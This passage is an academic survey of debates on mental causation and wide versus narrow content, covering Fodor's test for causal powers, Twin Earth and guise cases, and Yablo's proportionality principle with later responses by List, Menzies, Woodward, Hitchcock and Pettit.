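Suppose one cause has property P1 and its effect has Q1, while another cause has P2 and its effect has Q2. According to Fodor, the difference between P1 and P2 is a difference in causal power only if it is *not* a conceptual truth that causes that differ in having P1 or P2 have effects that differ in having Q1 or Q2. Thoughts about water lead people to drill for water, and thoughts about XYZ lead people to drill for XYZ. Fodor holds that this is a conceptual truth, so wide content fails the test.

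Stephen Stich objected that one could get around the test by describing the effects differently. Suppose that water is President Bush's favorite drink. It is not a conceptual truth that thoughts about water lead to behavior that concerns Bush's favorite drink. According to the reconstruction in Baker (1994), *Content and Context*, Fodor answered by adding a second condition, which applies to any property B that water-related behavior has. If it is a conceptual truth that, given that water-related behavior has B, someone with thoughts about water will behave in a way that has B, the difference still does not count. Fodor contrasts this with a case in which thinking about topology gives someone a headache. Headaches are painful, but it is not a conceptual truth that a person who thinks about topology is in pain, because topology might not have given anyone a headache.

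The coffee cup example passes if Anna's action is described as moving her hand *toward* the cup, but not if it is described as reaching *for* the cup. To reach for a cup is to move with the aim of getting it, so it is close to a conceptual truth that someone who acts on a desire for a particular cup is reaching for that cup. But moving toward the cup is a matter of direction, and no conceptual truth guarantees that her hand will go in the right direction. People who put on prism spectacles, for example, reach to one side of what they want until they have had some practice. The electron example passes for the same reason, since equal forces imply equal accelerations only given a law of physics.

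Fodor's test therefore does not defeat Jackson and Pettit, but it means they have to describe the effect without already mentioning what the agent was trying to do. They cannot show that wide content is relevant merely by saying that Oscar reaches for water while his duplicate reaches for XYZ.

Baker gives a different example that she thinks passes the test. The English word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. In another community, a word that sounds the same covers only jadeite. Two contestants, who are exact duplicates and do not know that there are two minerals, appear on matching quiz shows in the two communities. Each host holds up a piece of nephrite and asks what it is, and each contestant says, "The stone is jade." The English speaker wins the grand prize, and her duplicate wins nothing. Their beliefs have different contents and their answers have different effects,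 but there is no conceptual connection between a belief's truth conditions and winning a prize.

This example passes Fodor's test, but I doubt that the contents of the beliefs explain who wins. Suppose the losing contestant had flown in that morning and appeared on the English-language show instead. She would still have meant only jadeite by the word, but she would have won, because the host goes by what "jade" means in English. The way a community uses the word determines both what its members believe and what its quiz hosts accept, so the two can go together without the first explaining the second.

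Baker also imagines an international quiz in which translators work out what each contestant has said, so the duplicates get different verdicts in the same studio. Burge had proposed a similar case, in which Oscar and his duplicate are on a spaceship that carries both H2O and XYZ. Each asks for "water", and an attendant named Chloe brings them different drinks because she knows which planet each man comes from. Gaukroger (2016), in *Why Broad Content Can't Influence Behaviour*, replies that Chloe is responding to what she has observed of the men's histories and has only inferred what they want. If they changed places without her noticing, she would bring each man the wrong drink. The same reply works for the translators if they learn what a contestant means by learning where she comes from.

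Baker has a better argument against Fodor. Fodor accepts that some relational properties, such as being a planet, matter in science. He also accepts that two lumps of rock could be identical, molecule for molecule, even though only one was a planet. But he had earlier claimed that things with the same local microstructure have the same causal powers. If being a planet gives a rock causal powers that its duplicate lacks, these three claims are inconsistent.

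Fodor told Baker that he was not guilty of an earlier version of this inconsistency, but did not say which claim he would reject. The natural choice is the claim that causal powers depend only on local microstructure. But that claim is very close to the general principle behind the argument from duplicates, and without it there is much less reason to insist that psychology needs narrow content. Fodor later abandoned the idea that narrow content is important for psychology (*Narrow Mental Content*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

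### Narrow explanations of wide effects

In *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, Egan (1999) accepts that wide effects need explaining, but not that wide states explain them. Her main example is vision. Part of the visual system uses the small differences between the images in the two eyes to work out how far away things are. A computational theory describes this part as a device that computes a certain mathematical function. In our surroundings, the device's output varies with distance, so it helps us see depth. If light traveled along bent paths, the device would compute the same function, but its output would no longer indicate how far away things were.

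On Egan's view, the explanation of how people see depth therefore has two parts, a narrow description of the device and a description of the environment. To show why the device should be described narrowly, she adapts an example from Martin Davies. The "visex" is a component of one creature's visual system, and the "audex" is a physically identical component of another creature's auditory system. If someone swapped them, both creatures would carry on exactly as before. A theorist who classified the components by what they represent would miss that they are the same device.

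Egan's approach also works for Anna's cup. A narrow account of how Anna's brain turns patterns of light into arm movements, together with the position of the cup, implies that her hand will move toward the cup. It also implies where her hand would have gone if the cup had been somewhere else. Jackson and Pettit said that process explanations leave out this kind of modal information, and Egan counts supplying it as a virtue of her strategy.

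I think Jackson and Pettit can accept all of this. If we used Egan's account to calculate what Anna would do for each position of the cup, we would find that her hand went toward the cup every time, which is the pattern the wide explanation describes. The narrow account explains how Anna's brain maintains this pattern, but it does not show that the pattern doesn't exist. Egan also thinks that we can understand the device's computations as *vision* only once we interpret its states as representing things in the environment. She argues against the claim, which she finds in Christopher Peacocke, that wide effects *must* have wide explanations, but Jackson and Pettit do not need that claim.

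Egan also argues that, other things being equal, a narrower classification gives a theory more general laws, since the laws will apply to both Oscar and his duplicate. This is true of duplicates, though Egan calls Twin Earth cases "a philosophers' fiction". A wide classification is more general in another way, since it covers the common case of people who have the same goal but different internal states. For example, several people who want to get to the same post office may set out from different streets, and one may know it by its sign while another knows only the address, but we can predict that they will all end up in the same place.

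### The duplicate and the switched traveler

Jackson and Pettit's account can accommodate the basic case of the duplicate. The case shows that the movement of Anna's arm can occur without her wide goal, but a property can program for an effect even if something else could also bring it about, just as a hammer blow would also have cracked the flask.

The case is harder if Oscar's duplicate goes to sleep on Twin Earth and, without knowing it, wakes up on Earth. He still wants XYZ, because his desire depends on his past, but he goes to the tap and drinks water. Gaukroger uses such cases to argue that wide content is a poor guide to behavior. An observer who knew only that the man wanted XYZ would wrongly predict that he would drink XYZ. An observer who knew his intrinsic mental properties, and also knew that he was on Earth, would correctly predict that he would drink water. Even someone who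 knew only his intrinsic properties could correctly predict that he would drink whatever watery liquid was available.

The comparison is not quite fair, because only the successful observer knows where the man is. Someone who knew that he wanted XYZ, that he was on Earth, and that he could not tell XYZ from water would also predict that he would drink water. Still, the case shows that wanting XYZ ensures drinking XYZ only where the person can recognize XYZ or where nothing else could be mistaken for it. Pettit's definition allows for this, since it requires only that the lower-level properties generally produce the effect in the circumstances. But a wide goal may then stop programming for an effect as soon as the agent moves to a different environment.

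It also means that the coffee cup is an unusually favorable example. Anna can see the cup, so if it moves, her brain state changes accordingly. Oscar's connection to H2O is in the past, and nothing in his present situation would make him reach for H2O rather than XYZ if he had a glass of each in front of him. Gaukroger draws a similar distinction when she discusses an example from Gareth Evans: two men in different rooms each think "my cat is in this room", and they search different rooms even though they are internally alike. She accepts that swapping the men would not test such cases, because each man's thought would then be about the other room. But she points out that most externalist theories are about historical relations like Oscar's, not present ones like these. Jackson and Pettit's defense is therefore weakest for the kind of content in the Twin Earth example.

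### One object under two guises

The problem cases so far have involved different objects that the agent cannot tell apart. In other cases, an agent thinks of *one* object in two ways without realizing that it is the same object.

Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta, not knowing that she is his mother. If the content of his desire consists only of marriage and the woman herself, then wanting to marry Jocasta and wanting to marry his mother are the same wide goal. But what he does depends on how he thinks of her. He marries her when he thinks of her as the queen of Thebes, but he would have fled if he had thought of her as his mother. He had already left Corinth to avoid marrying the woman he believed to be his mother.

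Other examples are less dramatic. Carruthers's example, in *Content for psychology*, is someone who has heard of Pavarotti but does not know what he looks like. Seeing him on television, this person might say "yes" when asked whether that man is fat and "no" when asked whether Pavarotti is fat, though both questions are about the same man and the same property. Saul Kripke's example is Pierre, who grew up in France hearing that "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to London, learns English, and decides that "London" is ugly, without realizing that they are the same city. If we add that Pierre longs to be in the city he calls Londres, he might buy a plane ticket out of London, while a neighbor who also longs to be in London stays happily at home.

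These cases are a more serious problem for the program account than the duplicate is. The wide goal is supposed to ensure the effect, but Pierre's case shows that the goal can be present without the effect. The duplicate showed only that the effect can occur without the goal, which programming allows.

The obvious remedy is to include the guise in the content. Evans and John McDowell held that a thought about a particular thing involves both the thing and a way of thinking of it. On this view, wanting to marry Jocasta *as the queen* is a different goal from wanting to marry her *as his mother*, and the first can program for the wedding even though the second does not. *Content and Psychological Explanation* likewise defends a theory of content meant to distinguish Pierre's states without using narrow content.

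But this lets the internalist reply that the guise, or something very like it, seems to be narrow, since a duplicate of Oedipus on another planet would think of *his* queen in just the way Oedipus thinks of Jocasta. Evans and McDowell deny that one can separate the guise from its object in this way. If one can, then the narrow part of the content explains why Oedipus proposes instead of running away, and the woman herself seems to add nothing. The best answer is the one that worked for the coffee cup. Oedipus's story is a tragedy because he ends up married to *Jocasta*, and the woman herself is part of the explanation of that.

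After he stopped relying on narrow content, Fodor argued in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) that psychological laws can refer to wide content alone, because cases like that of Oedipus are exceptions. People generally find out the facts they need to get what they want, including whether two of their ways of thinking are about the same thing. If they did not, their plans would fail much more often than they do. Jackson and Pettit could say something similar, since a programming property only has to ensure its effect in most cases.

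How well this works depends on the subject matter. Few people are mistaken about who their mother is, but many do not know that paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug. Someone determined to take no more paracetamol today may well take two tablets of Tylenol. To predict what she will do, we have to know both which drug she wants to avoid and what she calls it.

### Two kinds of content, both programming

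Some critics reject the attempt to show that wide goals are causally relevant. Kuczynski (2007) discusses Jackson and Pettit's account in *Jackson and Pettit on program-causality and content-externalism*, part of a book that defends internalism about the content of thoughts but externalism about the meanings of words. On this view, Oscar and his duplicate use the word "water" for different liquids but do not have different desires. If this is right, there are no wide goals for program explanation to defend.

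*Causal Efficacy and Externalist Mental Content* (2002), an MIT doctoral dissertation, argues that externalism conflicts with our ordinary belief in mental causation. It proposes that a property F is not efficacious in producing an effect if something has F in virtue of having another property G that is sufficient, other things being equal, for the effect. Oscar wants water in virtue of his brain state together with his surroundings and history. This combination is sufficient for his arm to move, because his brain state alone is sufficient. So his wanting water is not efficacious in producing the movement.

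Jackson and Pettit would agree, but they do not think that a property has to be efficacious to be relevant. By the same condition, if Oscar has a *narrow* desire in virtue of a brain state that suffices for the movement, that desire is not efficacious either, unless it is identical to the brain state. The claim in Gaukroger's title has limited force against Jackson and Pettit, because they never said that broad content influences behavior in the sense of helping to produce it. Of her arguments, the one about prediction is the most troubling for them, because they do claim that we can tell from an agent's wide goals what the agent would do in a range of situations.

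In *Some Content is Narrow*, first published in 1993, Jackson and Pettit defend the existence of narrow content but reject the most common argument for it, which is that only narrow content could play the causal role that a scientific psychology requires. That argument usually relies on principles such as Fodor's methodological solipsism, on which mental processes are sensitive only to the non-semantic properties of representations, or Stich's principle of autonomy, on which psychologists should explain behavior only by properties that supervene on a person's current intrinsic properties. Jackson and Pettit think these principles face serious objections. They add that even a successful argument of this kind would show only that content "had better be narrow", not that any narrow content exists.

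So on their view Anna may have two desires, or one desire with two contents. Her narrow desire for the hot brown drink she sees in front of her programs for her arm's going out, and her wide desire for that particular cup of coffee programs for her hand's going toward that cup. But by Pettit's definition, the wide desire, combined with a belief about where the cup is, also programs for the arm's movement. The definition doesn't settle which of the two better explains that movement.

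## The proportionality requirement

On Jackson and Pettit's account, the fact that an elevator contains more than ten people in hats programs for its staying put, although the hats have nothing to do with it. The proportionality requirement rules out superfluous detail of this kind. Yablo proposed it in *Mental Causation* (1992) and later restated it in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*. He also hopes to show more than Jackson and Pettit, who hold that a desire ensures that something else will produce a movement. Yablo thinks that a mental state can itself cause the movement.

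### A pigeon that pecks at red

Yablo's best-known example is a pigeon named Sophie, who is trained to peck at red things of any shade and ignores everything else. When shown a round crimson patch, she pecks at it.

The patch's being crimson was enough to make her peck. Being red is a different property from being crimson, since scarlet things are red too. The exclusion principle therefore implies that the patch's redness was irrelevant to her pecking, which is absurd, because she learned to respond to red. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), add that citing crimson as the cause would be misleading, since it suggests that she would have ignored other shades of red.

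Red is a *determinable*, and crimson is one of its *determinates*. The logician W. E. Johnson introduced this distinction in 1921. *Mental Causation and the New Compatibilism* (Harbecke 2013) quotes Yablo's definition, which says that P determines Q when to be P is to be Q, "not simpliciter, but in a specific way." A crimson thing is red in a specific way, and a square is four-sided in a specific way. The terms are relative, as *Can determinable properties earn their keep?* points out, since red is a determinable of scarlet but a determinate of colored.

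Yablo conjectured that a pain is related to the brain state that realizes it in the same way that red is related to crimson. Being in that brain state would then be a specific way of being in pain, so it would not make the pain causally irrelevant, just as being crimson does not make being red irrelevant.

### Weaker conditions as parts of stronger ones

In the later paper, Yablo makes the same point about parts and wholes. He thinks the exclusion argument gets much of its force from a picture of neural states as a lower, prior level on which mental states depend. He concedes that if mental states did depend on neural states in this way, they would be mere by-products, as Thomas Huxley believed in the nineteenth century. Identifying a mental state with its realizer would avoid the problem only by denying that there are two things to relate. Yablo suggests that the closest relation after identity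 is that of part to whole.

The familiar kind of part is *extensive*. A hand is an extensive part of a body, and the Battle of the Bulge is an extensive part of the Second World War, because each takes up some of the space or time that the whole takes up. An *intensive* part is a weaker condition contained in a stronger one. When Socrates guzzled the hemlock, his drinking it was an intensive part of his guzzling it, because he could have drunk it without guzzling it but could not have guzzled it without drinking it. In general, A is an intensive part of B when restricting A to some of the possible worlds in which it occurs gives us B. An intensive part therefore occurs in more possible worlds than its whole.

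Determinables are intensive parts of their determinates, and conjuncts are intensive parts of conjunctions. If a pigeon pecks only at patches that are red and round, a patch's being both is enough to make her peck, but nobody would conclude that its redness is irrelevant. Extensive parts do not compete with their wholes either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gus steps on Lilian's toe. Gus and his foot both hurt her, but they did not do so independently, the way two assassins might.

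This removes an obstacle to the relevance of pain but does not show that pain is relevant. Gus's left ear is also part of Gus, but it had nothing to do with Lilian's toe. Yablo needs a way to tell which parts matter to a given effect.

### The principle

One possible cause, x, *screens off* another, y, from an effect e when e would still have occurred if x had occurred without y. Yablo's principle is that c causes e only if

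(i) no part of c screens c off from e, and

(ii) c screens off from e whatever c is part of.

Clause (i) rules out causes that contain more than is needed for the effect, and clause (ii) rules out causes that contain too little. The clauses apply to three properties of Sophie's patch as follows.

| Property | Clause (i) | Clause (ii) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimson | Fails. If the patch had been red but not crimson, she would still have pecked. | Passes. If it had been crimson but not round, she would still have pecked. | Too specific |
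| Red | Passes. If it had been colored but not red, she would not have pecked. | Passes. If it had been red but not crimson, she would still have pecked. | Proportional |
| Colored | Passes. If it had been visible but plain gray, she would not have pecked. | Fails. If it had been colored but not red, she would not have pecked. | Not specific enough |

We never have to ask what Sophie would have done in the impossible case where the patch was crimson but not red.

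Taken strictly, clause (ii) is too demanding. Being red is part of being red and well lit. If the patch had been red but in darkness, Sophie would not have pecked, so its redness does not screen off this larger condition. By the same reasoning, the cause would also have to include her being awake, and so on until it included everything her pecking depended on. In a 1997 paper, Yablo stated the clauses only for determinables and their determinates, which helps, because being red and well lit is not a shade of red. Without that restriction, we have to treat the lighting as a fixed background when we apply the principle.

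### Two steps against the exclusion argument

Suppose Maria burns her hand and winces. A brain state realizes her pain and is sufficient for the wince. According to the exclusion principle, nothing distinct from that brain state can then be relevant to the wince.

Yablo first says that the pain is part of the brain state, in the intensive sense, and so is not distinct from it in the way the principle requires. The boy in the cupola was not part of the clock's machinery, so the cogwheel and the clapper did exclude his orders. Kim comes close to accepting this distinction. In a passage that Harbecke quotes, he describes Sebastian's stroll and Sebastian's leisurely stroll as "different, if not entirely distinct, events", because the second includes the first.

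An opponent could agree that the pain and the brain state do not compete but still prefer to call the brain state the cause, because one cause is enough and a brain state is a less peculiar candidate than a pain. Yablo's second step is to argue that the pain fits the effect better. If a slightly different group of neurons had realized the same pain, Maria would still have winced. So the pain screens off the brain state, which fails clause (i) just as crimson did. The pain itself passes clause (i). Being in pain in her hand involves feeling something there, but feeling something is not enough, since she would not have winced if she had felt only a tickle.

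The brain state is still sufficient for the wince, and physiologists are not wrong to trace the wince to it. Yablo distinguishes causing an effect from being sufficient for it or relevant to it, and only causing requires proportionality. On Harbecke's reading, Yablo accepts that the pain and the brain state both influence the wince but denies that both cause it.

Which candidate is proportional depends on the effect. If Sophie's trainers had taught her to peck only at crimson, then crimson would be proportional to her pecking and red would not be specific enough. Similarly, Maria's pain explains why she winced, but it may not explain why one muscle in her cheek contracted a few milliseconds before another. Her exact brain state may be the better candidate for that. Yablo claims that the pain is the better candidate only to the extent that she would still have winced if a different brain state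 had realized it.

Pain is also an easier case than a desire for water. Oscar's duplicate shares his brain state but does not want water, so wanting water is not part of that brain state, and the first step does not apply to the desire.

### Are mental properties determinables?

Many critics deny that a pain is related to its realizer as red is to crimson. In *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008), Cox argues that the relation between a pain and its realizer fails three necessary conditions for determination.

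1. Determinates of the same determinable are incompatible. A patch cannot be both crimson and scarlet all over. But it seems possible for a person to have two different neural realizers of the same pain at once.
2. No property is a determinate of more than one determinable, leaving aside those that form a single series, like red and colored. But one complicated brain state might realize both a pain and a belief that it is raining.
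3. A determinable and its determinates belong to a single series of narrower and wider ranges. Crimson, red and colored are all ranges of color, and two shades of red differ in hue or brightness, which are ways for colors to differ. Two realizers of the same pain may differ only in which cells are firing, and this is not a way for *pains* to differ.

Worley (1997), in *Determination and mental causation*, reaches a similar conclusion. She develops a stricter account of determination than Yablo's and applies it to two common views of the mind: that each particular mental event is a physical event, and that mental properties are dispositions. Mental and physical properties do not meet her requirements on either view.

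Harbecke accepts that mental and physical properties are not related by determination in the traditional sense, but he thinks Yablo never needed them to be. Yablo had already loosened the notion. Water at 95 degrees Celsius has some exact microphysical property that guarantees this temperature, and Yablo counts that property as a determinate of the temperature, although nobody could discover the connection by analyzing concepts. Cox anticipates this reply and objects that a notion loose enough to cover mind and brain would no longer be an alternative to existing theories of how the two are related.

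Harbecke's main reply is that Yablo's theory depends on an account of *events*, and that Yablo uses colors only to introduce it. An event's *essence* consists of the properties without which it could not have occurred. Yablo includes only properties that concern what the event is actually like, not how it might have been. Suppose a valve suddenly becomes blocked. The blocking could have been gradual, but the sudden blocking could not. According to Yablo, these are two events with the same place, time and actual features. If F, G and H are among those features, the blocking might have the essence {F, G} and the sudden blocking the essence {F, G, H}, where H is suddenness. The second essence contains the first, so the sudden blocking cannot occur without the blocking.

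In the same way, the essence of Maria's brain event contains everything in the essence of her pain, and more. The two events coincide, but the pain could have occurred without the brain event. None of Cox's three conditions applies to this relation. For instance, two events can both include the blocking of the valve without being incompatible, and a single event can include several others.

This answers the objection well, but Harbecke thinks it leads to a new problem about what kind of properties make up the pain's essence. If they are mental, then the brain event, whose essence includes them, is partly mental too, and the mental properties seem redundant if the brain event's physical properties already suffice for the wince. If they are physical, the pain seems to be just a less specific physical event. If they are neither, then "mental" and "physical" are only labels.

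The second option seems the least bad. A physicalist could say that a pain *is* a physical event of a fairly unspecific kind, and that it can have many realizers because it is unspecific. But it is hard to say what physical property every human pain shares with every octopus pain. Harbecke suggests that it might be a pattern, which different materials can exhibit just as different pixels can make up the same picture.

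Yablo's first step depends on this account of events because it requires the pain to be part of the brain state. His second step assumes less, since we can ask whether Maria would still have winced if something else had realized her pain without first deciding whether the pain is a determinable. Peter Menzies took roughly this view. His *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation* (2006) argues that Yablo's observations about determinables lack the force Yablo thought they had, but point toward a better answer to the exclusion problem, one based on contrasts between what happened and its alternatives.

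### Causes as difference-makers

List and Menzies developed such an answer, which does not require mental properties to be determinables. They keep Yablo's idea that a cause should make a difference to its effect and define it directly. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G just in case

(i) G is present in every relevantly similar situation in which F is present, and

(ii) G is absent in every relevantly similar situation in which F is absent.

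In Sophie's case, the relevantly similar situations are those in which she has had the same training, her trainers present the patch in the same way, and nothing else interferes. This rules out differences in lighting. The patch's being red meets both conditions, but its being crimson fails condition (ii), because she also pecks at patches of other shades of red.

List and Menzies also apply the definition to quantities. Suppose a drug cures an illness at doses of 150 milligrams or more but not at lower doses, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150. Taking at least 150 milligrams made the difference to the patient's recovery. Taking more than 50 did not, because patients who take 100 stay ill, and neither did taking exactly 150, because patients who take 200 also recover.

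Their main example comes from research on monkeys, which Woodward had discussed earlier. Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech recorded the firing of individual neurons in a brain region that encodes plans to reach for things. They hoped to build devices that would let paralyzed people control machines by intending to move. Their program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy compared with 12.5% for guessing.

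Many sequences of individual neurons firing produce the same average rate, so many different sequences could realize a monkey's intention to reach for a certain piece of fruit. Suppose the monkey forms this intention, a particular sequence realizes it, and the monkey reaches. If that sequence had not occurred, another would probably have realized the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached. The sequence therefore fails condition (ii). If the monkey had not had the intention, it would not have reached, so the intention meets both conditions.

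The example works only if the monkey is likely to form the same intention in some other way. It is also idealized, as List and Menzies acknowledge when they set probabilistic causes aside. Predictions that are right two times in three do not show that every realizer of the intention leads to the same reach.

List and Menzies also state their conditions in terms of counterfactuals, which requires changing David Lewis's standard theory. According to Lewis, "if F were present, G would be present" is true when G is present in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which F is present. He also holds that no other world is as similar to ours as our own, so the counterfactual is automatically true if F and G are both actually present. Since the patch was colored and Sophie pecked, "if the patch were colored, she would peck" would be true, and condition (i) would not rule out a cause for being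 too general. List and Menzies therefore allow other worlds, such as one in which the trainers hold up a green patch, to count as being as similar to ours as our own.

List and Menzies's test can give a different result from Yablo's. Suppose Sophie's trainers have only crimson and green ink. If the patch had not been crimson, it would have been green, and she would not have pecked. By their test, being crimson and being red both make a difference to her pecking. By Yablo's test, crimson is still too specific, because he asks what would have happened if the patch had been red without being crimson, however unlikely that was. Yablo's answer seems better here, since what Sophie responds to does not depend on which inks her trainers have.

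### Interventions

An account of difference-making must also exclude things that merely accompany a cause, like the smoke near the melting wax. *Interventionists* such as James Woodward exclude them by considering only changes made by *interventions*. An intervention on the smoke changes it so that any resulting change in the wax comes only through the change in the smoke. Blowing the smoke away while leaving the fire alone is an intervention, and the wax still melts. On Woodward's account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability.

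By this standard, both the redness and the exact shade of Sophie's patch are causes of her pecking, since changing either could change what she does. Woodward uses proportionality to choose between descriptions of the cause. In 2010 he proposed that a description should accurately convey the conditions under which each alternative state of the effect would occur, and nothing else.

Laura Franklin-Hall objected that Woodward's condition does not favor red over particular shades. Suppose we consider only two colors, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so a description in terms of these two colors gives accurate information about when she pecks and includes no irrelevant differences. Woodward's condition seems to allow this description as readily as one in terms of red and not red.

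*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* answers with an account that combines Yablo's idea with a method from machine learning. The method, causal feature learning, starts from fine-grained data, such as the pixels of a digital image, and looks for the larger feature that affects some behavior, such as the red light that makes a self-driving car stop. In Sophie's case, we can represent each hue by a number of degrees from 0 to 360. Let *p*(peck | do(*x*)) be the probability that she pecks if an experimenter sets the hue to *x*. We then put two hues in the same group exactly when this probability is the same for both:

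*x*₁ ~ *x*₂ if and only if *p*(peck | do(*x*₁)) = *p*(peck | do(*x*₂)).

If Sophie always pecks at red and never at anything else, making the patch red has a *determinate* effect on her pecking, meaning that the effect is the same whichever shade of red the experimenter uses. By contrast, the effect of lowering total cholesterol may depend on which kind of cholesterol falls, so "lower the patient's total cholesterol" does not describe an intervention with a determinate effect.

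On this account, a proportional cause is the least specific one whose effects are determinate. Determinacy corresponds to Yablo's requirement that a cause be enough for its effect, but it also applies when the cause only makes the effect probable. The property of not being scarlet doesn't have determinate effects, because crimson and cyan patches both have it and Sophie pecks only at the crimson ones.

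The account also gives a reason to prefer red to scarlet. If every red patch makes Sophie peck and no other patch does, then scarlet patches make her peck and cyan ones do not. But someone who knows only about scarlet and cyan cannot tell what she would do with crimson or green. The proportional claim is therefore more informative, although it describes the patch less precisely. Woodward and Thomas Blanchard have replied to Franklin-Hall in similar ways.

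She also raised a second challenge. Suppose Sophie also pecks when tickled. The disjunctive cause, being shown red or being tickled, would then seem more proportional to her pecking than being shown red. The reply is that this depends on which possibilities we are considering. If tickling is one of them, the odd-looking disjunctive cause is more proportional, and if not, the question does not arise. This reply is consistent, but it means proportionality will not always pick out a cause that anyone would naturally mention.

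Determinacy is also rare outside idealized examples. If Sophie pecks at scarlet patches 95% of the time and at crimson ones 94% of the time, then making a patch red does not have a determinate effect, and the account requires us to distinguish scarlet from crimson. Similarly, if different neurons can realize an intention, its effects may well differ slightly depending on which ones do. Applied strictly, the account would then favor the neurons over the intention as the cause. The paper leaves open whether to relax the requirement, and a defender of mental causation has good reason to want it relaxed.

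Hitchcock raises a different doubt in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*. A hook can hold 20 pounds, and a 32-pound picture hung on it falls. By Yablo's principle, the picture fell because it weighed more than 20 pounds, not because it weighed 32. But we could also explain the fall by giving the picture's exact weight and a rule for which weights make a picture fall from that hook. This explanation leaves nothing out and contains nothing false. Hitchcock suggests that philosophers favor "more than 20 pounds" because they expect a single description of the cause to convey both what happened and how the effect depends on the cause.

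Hitchcock also thinks that weight in pounds is the more useful variable, because it helps determine what the picture will cost to ship and whether he can lift it. Weighing more than 20 pounds matters only because of this hook. Woodward, in reply, agrees that the exact weight and the rule capture everything that proportionality was meant to capture. He still thinks proportionality is useful, because it shows when we can leave out detail. For instance, we can explain the pressure of a thin gas without knowing the position of every molecule.

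Hitchcock's point applies to brains too. A complete list of Maria's possible brain states, with a rule for which ones lead to wincing, would fully specify when she winces. Proportionality shows that we can explain the wince by her pain without knowing the list or the rule, not that the brain-state explanation is wrong. Desires also do well by Hitchcock's other standard, since Anna's desire to get to the post office helps explain which way she turns, whom she asks for directions, and why she is annoyed to find it closed.

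### Many properties program, but few make the difference

In *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem* (2017), Philip Pettit returns to the program model to compare it with List and Menzies's account. He now requires that every possible realizer of a programming property would bring about the effect, not just most of them. A property makes a difference to an effect when its presence programs for the effect and its absence also programs for the effect's absence.

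The additional condition excludes the hats, because the elevator would also not have moved with eleven bareheaded people in it. It also excludes the man's contraceptive pills, since he would not have become pregnant without them.

Many properties in a hierarchy can program for the same effect. Sophie would have pecked at the patch however its being red was realized, and the same is true of its being crimson and of its being crimson and round. But at most one of these properties can make the difference in Pettit's sense. Supposing that red and crimson both do leads to a contradiction. Sophie would peck at a scarlet patch, because the presence of red programs for pecking, but she would also not peck at it, because the absence of crimson programs for not pecking.

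This argument assumes that scarlet patches are among the possibilities we are considering. List and Menzies consider only situations similar enough to the actual one, and they prove that a property and its realizer can then both make a difference, as red and crimson do when the trainers' only red ink is crimson. In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger objects to their account and develops an alternative that builds on Yablo's earlier work.

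The same reasoning applies to any two properties that can occur separately within the range of cases we are considering, whether or not one realizes the other. Anna's wide and narrow desires for the coffee can both program for the movement of her arm. But if the range includes cases in which she has one desire without the other, at most one can make the difference to that movement.

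## Whether narrow content is always the better-fitting cause

Proportionality favored Maria's pain over her brain state as the cause of her wince because the brain state included detail that the wince did not require. The same reasoning seems to count against Oscar's desire for water. His duplicate on Twin Earth does not want water but still reaches out, so whatever connects Oscar's desire with H2O also looks like unnecessary detail. Yablo himself states the objection this way. An opponent of wide content will propose removing the extra detail and calling what is left the cause.

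Yablo's reply depends on the exact wording of his principle. Clause (i) requires only that no *part* of a cause screen it off from the effect, so it does not apply to things that are not parts of the cause.

### Thick and thin desires

Suppose we describe Oscar as wanting water and thinking of it as the clear, drinkable liquid in the glass in front of him. Anyone in that state must also have the narrow desire that Oscar shares with his duplicate, and that desire remains complete if we take away the connection with H2O. Yablo calls such a state *thick*. Its narrow part screens it off from his reaching for the glass, because Oscar would still have reached if he had had the narrow desire without wanting water. Yablo concedes that thick states may violate proportionality.

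Suppose we say only that Oscar wants water. A chemist who thinks of it as H2O can want water, and so can a French child who calls it "eau" or a traveler who wants some of whatever comes out of the village pump. These people share no single narrow desire, so wanting water does not contain the narrow desire for the clear liquid in the glass. Yablo calls a state *thin* if taking away its connection with the environment leaves too little to make up a narrow state. Oscar's narrow desire still screens off his thin desire from the reaching, but it is not part of the thin desire, so clause (i) does not apply.

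Yablo had made the same point about parts in *Wide Causation* (1997). Rubenstein's *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* reports him as arguing that neither a wide state nor its internal counterpart is more general than the other. The duplicate has the internal state without the wide one, and the chemist has the wide state without Oscar's internal one.

But being thin is not enough to make a property relevant. Rubenstein discusses an objection about a coin that makes a certain sound when it hits the floor. The coin's size and shape matter to the sound, and its value does not. Yet its size and shape are not part of its value, since a mint could issue a coin of the same value in another shape. The sound even depends on the value in a way, because laws and customs connect the values of coins with their sizes so reliably that if this coin had been worth a different amount, it would have been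 a slightly different size and sounded different.

Yablo could answer with clause (ii), which requires a cause to screen off whatever it is part of. The coin's value is part of a larger condition, having this value, size and shape. If the coin had been worth the same but shaped differently, it would have made a different sound, so its value was not enough for the sound.

But the same test applies to thin desires. Wanting water is part of every thick desire for water, so it is enough for the reaching only if Oscar would still have reached if he had thought of water in some other way. If he had wanted water without realizing that there was any in the glass, he would have left the glass alone. Thinness lets a desire satisfy clause (i), but the less a state settles about how a person thinks, the less it settles about what the person will do. Yablo needs a reason to believe that different ways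 of having the same wide state lead to the same behavior.

### Superproportionality and Russell's argument

An opponent may find the distinction between parts and other rivals too convenient. If the narrow desire screens off the wide one, why should it matter whether it is part of it? Yablo replies that the opponent now needs a much stronger principle, which he calls *superproportionality*. On this principle, c causes e only if

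(i) no other candidate cause screens c off from e, and

(ii) c screens off every other candidate cause from e.

A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of Yablo's collected papers points out that under this rule no event could have more than one cause and, given some reasonable assumptions, many events would have none.

Yablo builds an argument against superproportionality from material in Bertrand Russell's essay *On the Notion of Cause*. Suppose c causes a later event e through something in between, d. Then c is not really enough for e, because e would not have followed if something had prevented d. Nor is c required for e, because once d has occurred, it makes no difference whether c did. So a cause could never come before its effect. Russell added that if a cause lasts for any length of time, one could alter its earlier part without altering the effect, so the true cause shrinks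 toward the moment of the effect.

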